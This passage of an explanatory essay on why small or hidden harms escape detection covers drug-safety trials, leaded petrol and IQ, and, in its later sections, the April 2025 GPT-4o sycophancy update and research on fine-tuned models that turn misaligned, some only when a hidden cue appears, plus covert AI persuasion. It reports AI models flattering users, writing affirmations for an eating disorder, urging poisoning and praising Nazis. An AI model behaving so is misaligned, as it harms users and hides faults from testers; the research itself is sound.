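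A finding of "no significant increase" does not rule out a small one. Each group had about 2,030 people. If 4% of people would have had a moderate or severe problem whatever they took, chance alone could shift the difference between two groups by about 1.2 percentage points either way. The margin is wider for smokers with psychiatric illness, because they made up only part of each group. The trial was far too small to assess the risk of suicide itself. Even if none of the 2,030 people on varenicline had killed themselves, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at about 1 in 680.

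The trial also left out the people doctors would worry about most. Participants with a psychiatric illness had to have gone six months without a flare-up, and *Factors associated with the efficacy of smoking cessation treatments* notes that researchers excluded anyone they thought at imminent risk of self-harm. The researchers could hardly have included these people, but their absence makes the result less reassuring for someone in the middle of a breakdown.

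Whether bupropion appears to cause psychiatric problems depends on how severe a problem must be to count. The main measure in EAGLES included only moderate and severe problems. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a 2023 review, counted problems of any severity and concluded that bupropion does cause more of them, although over 95% of its data on such problems came from EAGLES. It cites separate evidence that varenicline does not. So varenicline was cleared under both counts, but bupropion probably has mild psychiatric effects that the main measure in EAGLES left out.

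### Why reports misled in both directions

Monitoring after release relies heavily on reports that doctors, patients and companies send to regulators. Analysts look for drugs whose reports mention a problem much more often than reports about other drugs. This worked well in one respect for dopamine agonists. *Reports of pathological gambling, hypersexuality, and compulsive shopping* (2014) counted 710 such reports to the FDA about these drugs and found a very strong link. People rarely report gambling as a side effect of a medicine, so even a few reports stand out. But low mood is common in people who are giving up cigarettes, and hundreds of reports of it may be very weak evidence that a drug caused it.

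Reports are much worse at showing how common a harm is. DOMINION's interviewers questioned fewer than 2,000 patients on pramipexole, ropinirole or an older drug, pergolide, and found 340 with a disorder, nearly half as many cases as the 2014 study found in the FDA's files. Anyone judging the risk from the reports alone would have thought it tiny.

The FDA's decisions reflect this difficulty. In 2016 the campaign group Public Citizen asked the FDA to put a boxed warning on dopamine agonists, and in April 2019 it sued while waiting for a final answer, according to its *Petition to the FDA to Require a Black-Box Warning*. Sleep Review reports that the FDA refused the boxed warning that October but required clearer wording for people with restless legs. So varenicline carried the strongest warning for seven years over a harm that a trial could not confirm, while drugs with a well-documented effect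 on behaviour never got one. The decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because suicide is worse than gambling and the dopamine agonists' labels already mentioned compulsive behaviour. But the reports about varenicline at least led regulators to demand a proper trial.

A trial of dopamine agonists could have been much smaller than EAGLES. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group, an ordinary size for a Parkinson's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference that DOMINION found (17% versus 7%). They would have to follow the patients for a few years instead of six months and ask them about gambling, sex, shopping and food. Weiss's racetrack case suggests they would also have to ask the patients' families.

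## Leaded petrol: a loss of intelligence too small to see in one child

A child who had lost four or five IQ points to lead would seem ordinary, and nobody would know what the child would have scored without the exposure. Doctors could not discover the loss by asking the patient or the family, as they can with compulsive gambling. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, but *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of such losses to 1979.

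### Poisoned workers

In the early 1920s, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which let manufacturers build more powerful cars. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Over a few days in October 1924, five of the 49 men who worked with the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). At a DuPont plant, workers hallucinated insects so often that they called it the House of the Butterflies.

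Nobody could overlook these deaths, and New York City and other places banned leaded petrol. General Motors was already paying the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that let the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, veto publication. The bureau published reassuring results the day after the fifth man died, and several leading scientists criticised them. In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales. The Surgeon General, who headed the US Public Health Service, held a conference that called for a new, entirely publicly funded investigation.

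### The 252 men in Ohio

The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports that a committee of seven scientists sent investigators to Dayton and Cincinnati, in the region where leaded petrol had been in general use longest. The investigators examined 134 drivers, garage workers and petrol handlers who used leaded petrol, 57 similar men who used ordinary petrol, and 61 factory workers who breathed lead dust.

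This was a careful study for its time. One doctor took the work histories, and the others examined nearly all the men without knowing who had used which fuel. The study included factory workers to check that its methods could detect lead poisoning, and the methods did detect it. More than 80% of the factory workers excreted lead above a chosen level, and some had definite symptoms. Of the garage workers and petrol handlers who used leaded petrol, 15% excreted lead above that level.

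The doctors found no clear case of lead poisoning among the men who used leaded petrol, although those who handled it at work had absorbed slightly more lead. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use.

By the rule of three, finding no recognisable poisoning in 134 men limits its rate to at most about 1 in 45 over roughly two years. The result provides almost no information about intelligence. The doctors asked the men about their memory but gave them no mental test. Even with an IQ test, comparing groups of 134 and 57 would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least six or seven points. The doctors examined no children. Leaded petrol also never exceeded 5% of sales in either city, so the men were exposed to far less of it in the street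 than people would be later.

The committee recognised several of these limits. It warned that longer use might lead to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character" and urged the government to continue the research, but the Public Health Service left that to the industry.

### Kehoe's standard

Robert Kehoe, a doctor General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate the poisonings, did much of the later research. He became Ethyl's medical director, and the lead industry built his laboratory and paid almost all of his salary. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces the industry's defence over the next four decades to what Kehoe told the 1925 conference. Kehoe promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed leaded petrol was an actual hazard. Until then, he argued, nobody should throw away such a useful product "on the basis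 of opinion".

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought companies should instead have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. He predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

Kehoe's standard is reasonable for dangers that people would notice. When harm is unlikely to be detected, the standard keeps a product on sale because nobody has looked in the right way, and for leaded petrol, the companies that stood to lose from a discovery were paying for most of the research. But Henderson's rule is impossible to satisfy if taken literally. A defender of leaded petrol pointed out in 1975 that nobody can be absolutely certain that any substance is safe. Dijkstra made the same point about software.

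By the early 1970s, the United States was adding more than 270,000 tons of lead to petrol each year. Kehoe maintained that some lead in the body was normal, and that young children did not develop lead poisoning below about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson replied that Kehoe had confused typical levels with natural ones. He estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. If he was right, the "normal" people in Kehoe's comparisons were contaminated too. He also suggested that recognisable poisoning was only the extreme end of a range of effects, some of which doctors might not be able to detect.

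### A few points against a spread of 15

Before 1970, American health officials defined excessive exposure as a blood lead level of 60 µg/dL or more. According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, children begin to show visible symptoms, such as stomach pain and clumsiness, at roughly that level. A rule based on symptoms cannot detect a harm that slightly lowers many children's test scores.

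Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Suppose that lead lowers the IQ of every child in one of two otherwise identical towns by 4.5 points. If a doctor picks one child at random from each town, the child from the town with lead will have the higher score 42% of the time. But lead nearly doubles the share of children scoring below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, from 2.3% to 4.5%, and halves the share scoring above 130. *Brain Tax* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that researchers often call effects like this "clinically insignificant", which may be true of each child but misleading about the population.

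To detect the difference, researchers have to compare averages. The number of children they need in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ difference in points)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Real difference in IQ | Children needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 35 |
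| 4.5 points | about 175 |
| 2 points | about 900 |
| 1 point | about 3,500 |

A study of over a thousand children can still be too small to detect a slight difference if one group is much smaller than the other. *Impact of Low Blood Lead Concentrations on IQ and School Performance* compared 1,016 Chinese children with blood lead below 8 µg/dL and 103 with 10 µg/dL or more. The second group scored 2.7 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of those sizes, researchers could expect to detect only a gap of more than 4 points.

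A large sample also doesn't help if the groups differ in other ways. Children with more lead in their blood often came from poorer families, and poverty can lower test scores too.

### Needleman's milk teeth

Researchers also had to find out how much lead a child had absorbed years earlier. Blood is a poor record of this. In one large set of children, average blood lead peaked at 17.8 µg/dL in early childhood and had fallen to 9.4 by the age of five to seven. Teeth are a longer-lasting record. Herbert Needleman and colleagues (1979) collected milk teeth shed by schoolchildren near Boston and measured the lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel. They then compared children who had a lot of lead in their teeth with those who had little.

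None of the children had obvious lead poisoning, but those with more lead did worse on IQ tests and on tests of how they processed language and sounds. They also behaved worse at school. The researchers could detect the harm because they had a lasting trace of exposure, a comparison group and a measured outcome. The Ohio investigators also had a comparison group, but they hadn't measured mental ability.

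By the late 1970s, it was hard to find American children unexposed to lead who could serve as a comparison group. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, 99.8% of young children in a national survey from 1976 to 1980 had blood lead above 5 µg/dL. Needleman could still compare children with more and less lead, but he would have found no effect this way if they had all absorbed the same amount.

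Critics, notably the psychologist Claire Ernhart, objected that he had excluded too many children and had not properly allowed for differences between families. Either fault could create a difference that lead had not caused. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Inquiries by his university and the federal government did not find misconduct.

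Settling the dispute required evidence from other children. In 1990 Needleman and a colleague combined 12 later studies and concluded that the evidence strongly supported harm at low doses. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* describes a more cautious 1994 review of 26 studies by Stuart Pocock and colleagues. They thought low exposure might cause a small loss of IQ, but that researchers still had to consider other explanations.

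### Seven groups of children

*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled seven studies from the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. The studies followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy and tested their IQ when they were between about five and ten. None of the children came from Needleman's 1979 sample.

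The team adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and how much stimulation the home provided. This reduced the estimated effect of lead by about 40%, so critics had been right to worry about family differences. After the adjustment, children with 30 µg/dL of lead in their blood still scored an estimated 6.9 points lower than children with 2.4 µg/dL, with a plausible range of 4.2 to 9.4 points. Most of the loss came at the lowest levels:

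| Rise in blood lead | Estimated loss of IQ |
|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 µg/dL | 3.9 points |
| 10 to 20 µg/dL | 1.9 points |
| 20 to 30 µg/dL | 1.1 points |

More than half of the loss therefore occurred below 10 µg/dL, the threshold that American officials had set in 1991.

Ernhart, originally one of the investigators, objected that at these low levels only one of the four measures of exposure was significantly linked to IQ. In *Lead and IQ in Children*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied that the team, including Ernhart, had agreed in advance to concentrate on whichever measure predicted IQ best. Agreeing in advance prevents researchers from changing the rule after seeing the results, but picking the strongest link still tends to exaggerate it. Only 103 children had never had a reading of 7.5 µg/dL or more, and 69 of them lived in Rochester, New York, so the exact size of the loss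 at the lowest levels is uncertain.

The result across nearly the full range of exposure is much firmer. All four measures gave a loss of between 4 and about 7 points, and leaving out any one study changed the main estimate by at most about an eighth. Nobody assigned children to lead exposure at random, so some unmeasured difference between families could still explain part of the loss. But experiments on rodents and monkeys make it hard to believe that lead has no effect.

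### 824 million IQ points

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, used these results to estimate the total IQ loss among everyone living in the United States in 2015. They estimated how many people had each level of lead in their blood as small children, multiplied each number by the IQ loss for that level, and added up the results. The total was 824 million IQ points, or an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points.

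National measurements of blood lead began only in 1976, so the researchers estimated children's levels for 1940 to 1975 from the amount of leaded petrol Americans had used. They assumed that blood lead had risen with petrol use in the same way that it later fell. Studies in other countries support this, but lead that had built up in city soil may have distorted the relationship. They also assumed that the pooled study had measured an effect of lead itself and that lead had affected earlier generations in the same way.

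The total is therefore much less precise than it looks. The uncertainty in the pooled study alone would put it anywhere from about 500 million to 1.1 billion IQ points. The total also includes losses from other sources of lead, such as paint and pipes, although headlines attributed all of it to petrol.

Lead may have changed personality as well as IQ. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports a later estimate, also involving McFarland and Reuben, that lead shifted neuroticism and conscientiousness across the population. A slight loss of conscientiousness would be at least as hard to detect in one person as the loss of a few IQ points.

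### Acting before the proof

Needleman's results came 56 years after leaded petrol first went on sale, which makes leaded petrol a good example of the slow feedback that worries Wentworth. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limits on health grounds in 1972, somewhat before those results. The agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. Its case rested mainly on blood changes at lead levels above 40 µg/dL, which it took as an early sign of damage to the nervous system. Officials struggled to find scientists who would support the proposal in public.

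This was a workable alternative to both Kehoe's rule and Henderson's, because officials could act on a warning sign without proof of harm or safety. Even so, the United States did not ban leaded petrol until 1996, according to KFF Health News' *Exposure To Lead In Gas As Kids Dulled IQ* (2022). By then, the people who had lost the most were between 25 and 30 years old.

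## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a change of manner that passed review

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's review before the release missed this, partly because the people who tried the new version liked it. The company needed only a weekend after the release to see that the update was faulty, whereas researchers needed half a century to show what leaded petrol did to children's intelligence.

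### How OpenAI reviewed an update

ChatGPT then ran on the GPT-4o model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made them. Staff fine-tuned a base model on examples of good answers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers on qualities including correctness, safety and whether users liked them. Staff often tested many small changes separately before combining them in one model.

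The combined model then went through four kinds of check. Automated tests measured its performance on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and conversation. Experts inside the company talked to it in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help a malicious user, and a bad result could block the launch. Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

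### What the checks found

The April update combined changes to how ChatGPT used fresh data, user feedback and its memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither of OpenAI's two public accounts reports retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy went away.

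The automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The launch review had no test for sycophancy either. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for a while and studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the review. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over the testers' vague concerns and launched the update.

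OpenAI later said this was the wrong call. The mistake was easier to make than it now looks, because experts who try many versions will often dislike something about one of them. How much weight the testers' doubts deserved depends on how often such doubts had proved right before, which OpenAI doesn't say.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI found that the model was also fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users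 at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday.

The users in the A/B test were ordinary users too, yet they hadn't revealed the fault. One reason is that the company measured their ratings and usage, while people described the problem in words after the release. Surgical patients' answers differ in the same way when researchers ask what they remember instead of whether they were satisfied. The release also reached far more people, and the change was sudden enough for them to compare ChatGPT with how it had behaved a week earlier.

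If the model had always been a little sycophantic, there would have been no better earlier version to compare it with. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary from May 2025, points out that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, and that the update made this much worse. Restoring the old version undid the sudden change but did not necessarily remove the milder sycophancy that preceded it.

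### A fault that raised the score

User ratings help find many faults, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but they are poor at detecting flattery because people enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted flattering chatbots more and were more inclined to use them again. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected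 by chance.

People may also rate faults other than flattery highly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory. People who heard the case for it rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who heard the case against it.

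If sycophantic updates pass an A/B test more often than others do, a pass makes it more likely that an update is sycophantic. A test that simply couldn't detect sycophancy would leave the odds unchanged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an update has a 10% chance of being sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates pass but only 60% of the others do. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 90/60, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 6, so the chance that the update is sycophantic rises to about 14%. Adding more users to the test wouldn't help, because it would only make the company more certain that people preferred the new version.

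OpenAI also used the same kind of rating in training and in the test. Training that increases thumbs-up ratings will tend to look like an improvement in a test that counts them, whether or not the answers got better. This is close to what Wentworth warned about in 2022. It is a separate problem from fine-tuning's unexpected side effects on behaviour nobody was rewarding.

An average rating can also hide disagreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in roughly 9% of the discussions, including a worry that constant validation encourages people to cut off friends and family. Other users welcomed sycophancy, some because they were using ChatGPT as a kind of therapist.

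### Has flattery fallen since?

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review and treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also said it would give more weight to its hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes fit what went wrong. The withdrawn model can also be used to check new sycophancy tests, which should detect its sycophancy, much as new tests of frontal damage had to detect EVR's.

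OpenAI's promises in the first account to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between personalities are less convincing. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who talked to a flattering chatbot every other day for three weeks felt slightly better understood by it as time went on. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction might therefore reward the same fault, and many people given a choice of personalities will choose the flattering one.

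Evidence about later models is patchy. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found all of them sycophantic. Futurism's *Paper Finds That Leading AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT and Claude Remain Incredibly Sycophantic* notes that they included GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after the incident. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes GPT-4o praising the intention to clean up of a person who had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins.

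The 51% is hard to interpret because every post in the set had the same verdict, so any mistake counts as flattery and random guessing would have scored 50%. A set of ordinary requests for advice is better evidence because people answered those too. They endorsed the user's action only 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. Newspapers widely reported that AI affirms users "49% more often" than people do, but this figure appears to be the average percentage-point difference across three sets of questions, not a relative increase.

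When the study came out in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The closest evidence from late 2026 is about political slant. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment run just before the American midterm elections. Princeton researchers had 160 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated the slant of each answer without knowing whether memory was on. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. A repeat after the election, described in *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), found a shift of 0.08, which was not quite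 statistically significant but is compatible with the first result.

That is a shift of roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and it came from what the answers emphasised. No user could have seen it in a single reply. The shift suggests that some tendency to tell people what they want to hear persists in 2026, in a much subtler form than in April 2025, but it can't show whether flattery overall has increased or decreased.

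### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply, and the effects were larger. Making the reply less warm and human made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that a human had written it.

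In a news release quoted by HealthDay, Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, said users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. If he is right, asking users whether a chatbot has affected their judgement would reveal very little. The experiment could detect the effect because it compared two groups and didn't rely on anyone noticing a change.

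It is less clear which chatbot caused the difference. The comparison was between a flattering model and a more candid one, so the candid model may have caused some of the gap by persuading people that they had been wrong. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found that one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral one did. Cheng's team asked a slightly different question, but this result is a reason to doubt that flattery explains the whole difference. All these experiments also measured what people said straight after a conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

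The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people, some of whom used no chatbot. By the end, those who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility didn't change.

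This gap of 0.2 standard deviations is as hard to see in one person as the loss of a few IQ points. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the flattering chatbot will be the less satisfied about 56% of the time. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot could also influence people by arguing with them, and might do so without their realising. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

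Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.36, or 21 points, for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users sit through an argument about politics.

The contrast is probably overstated, because persuasion fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), AI models shifted people's views by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but the shift was only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. If the 21 points faded by the same proportion, about 3 would remain. People in the covert group may also have heard few arguments, since the chatbot could make them only when the subject came up.

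If the experiment's three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people. By the same formula that gives the number of children needed to detect a loss of IQ, a simple comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. The margin of error is about 0.085 either way. The researchers knew what people had thought beforehand, which would narrow that margin, but an estimate of 0.034 is still hard to distinguish from zero. The experiment is good evidence against a large covert effect, but reliably detecting one as small as 0.034 with a simple comparison would take about 13,600 people in each group.

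Small effects could still matter, since a shift of one percentage point among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be five million people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, there should be signs of it by now, and that there are none. This is a good argument against dramatic effects, but a one-point shift in public opinion would be invisible without a comparison group.

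AI companies have enough users to look for such effects. An A/B test is already an experiment with a comparison group, and 13,600 people are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Besides counting thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI could ask both groups about a quarrel they were having or how satisfied they were with their friends. It would have to decide in advance which changes to look for, and users might reasonably object to its keeping records of their opinions and friendships.

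## Narrow training with wide effects on AI models

OpenAI could have foreseen that rewarding thumbs-up ratings might produce flattery. But fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody rewarded, on subjects that training never covered.

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers, called weights. During fine-tuning, a program shows the model a few examples at a time and shifts millions of weights slightly to make similar text more likely. The same weights also help produce the model's answers on other subjects. A developer can list every change, but nobody can tell from the list what the model will now write about medicine or marriage. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

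### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that hackers could exploit. None of the examples mentioned the security holes.

The researchers then asked about other things. When they wrote as someone fed up with their husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It also praised the Nazis and wrote that AI should rule the world. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

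*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. In one, the researchers kept the requests but supplied secure code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. In the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, at least on the standard questions. The misalignment apparently came from training the model to give insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

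The team also compared the model trained on insecure code with models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. It gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than they did, yet it refused to provide a recipe for napalm. One refusal is weak evidence, but many safety tests mainly check whether a model refuses such requests, and this model might have done well on them.

Other narrow training has similar effects. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports tips, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. Such percentages are only roughly comparable, because another AI model usually judges the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially changes the rate for the same answers.

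### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when researchers worded the questions to resemble a coding task. In other experiments, almost all the misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained a specific cue.

In one of these, Betley's team chose the cue, an instruction to put the answer between two markers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless-looking questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Only the 90 questions included the instruction. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt included the instruction, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions.

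Cues can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good answers from ordinary conversations, as a real training set might mix some bad data with good. They then asked the standard questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
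| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

In the second row, nine-tenths of the training data was insecure code, yet the model appeared almost free of bad behavior. Presumably it had learned to behave badly in text that looked like code and well in text that looked like conversation. In one of the original controls, training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching seemed harmless in 2025. The last row shows that such training did affect GPT-4.1 when the question mentioned a class, though it had almost no such effect on GPT-4o.

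The cue does not have to involve code. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about boredom on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

A tester who doesn't know the cue will miss the problem, however many questions they ask without it, but one who knows the cue can easily find the problem in most of these models. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, a tester needs to ask about a dozen questions with the cue if the rate of misaligned answers is 22.3%, and about 730 if it is 0.41%.

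### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

A security expert could have spotted the fault in Betley's examples, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues passed a trait from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it.

Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, which removed 23% to 38% of the sequences, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest, and the student showed a preference for owls too. Code and written reasoning could also carry traits.

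The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had the same starting model, and the paper's mathematical result helps to explain why. Suppose that both start with the same weights and that training has changed the teacher's by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ. Training the student to copy that output shifts its weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the shift by Δ:

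Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

Because a square can't be negative, a small training step moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is also different, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

This calculation covers one small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed, but in most experiments the teacher only received an instruction, such as "You love cats." In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote built a similar shift into the student's activations. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was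 writing, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the shift in a trained student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

They could also predict which preferences would spread. For four of the 16 animals they tried on one model, adding the shift directly never made the model name the animal, and students did not acquire a preference for any of those four.

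It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle. Blank and colleagues saw it only when fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all the weights. However, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that ordinary sentences carried traits when a teacher model merely paraphrased them, although only two of the five traits tested spread strongly.

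A preference for owls is harmless, and anyone who suspects a model has it can ask the model. The problem is more serious for developers who train one model on another's output and rely on checking that output. A reader checking these lists of numbers has almost no chance of detecting a problem, because no individual sequence looks wrong.

### Looking for the change inside the model

If neither the training data nor ordinary questions reveal a change, researchers can examine the model's activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the activations down into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text.

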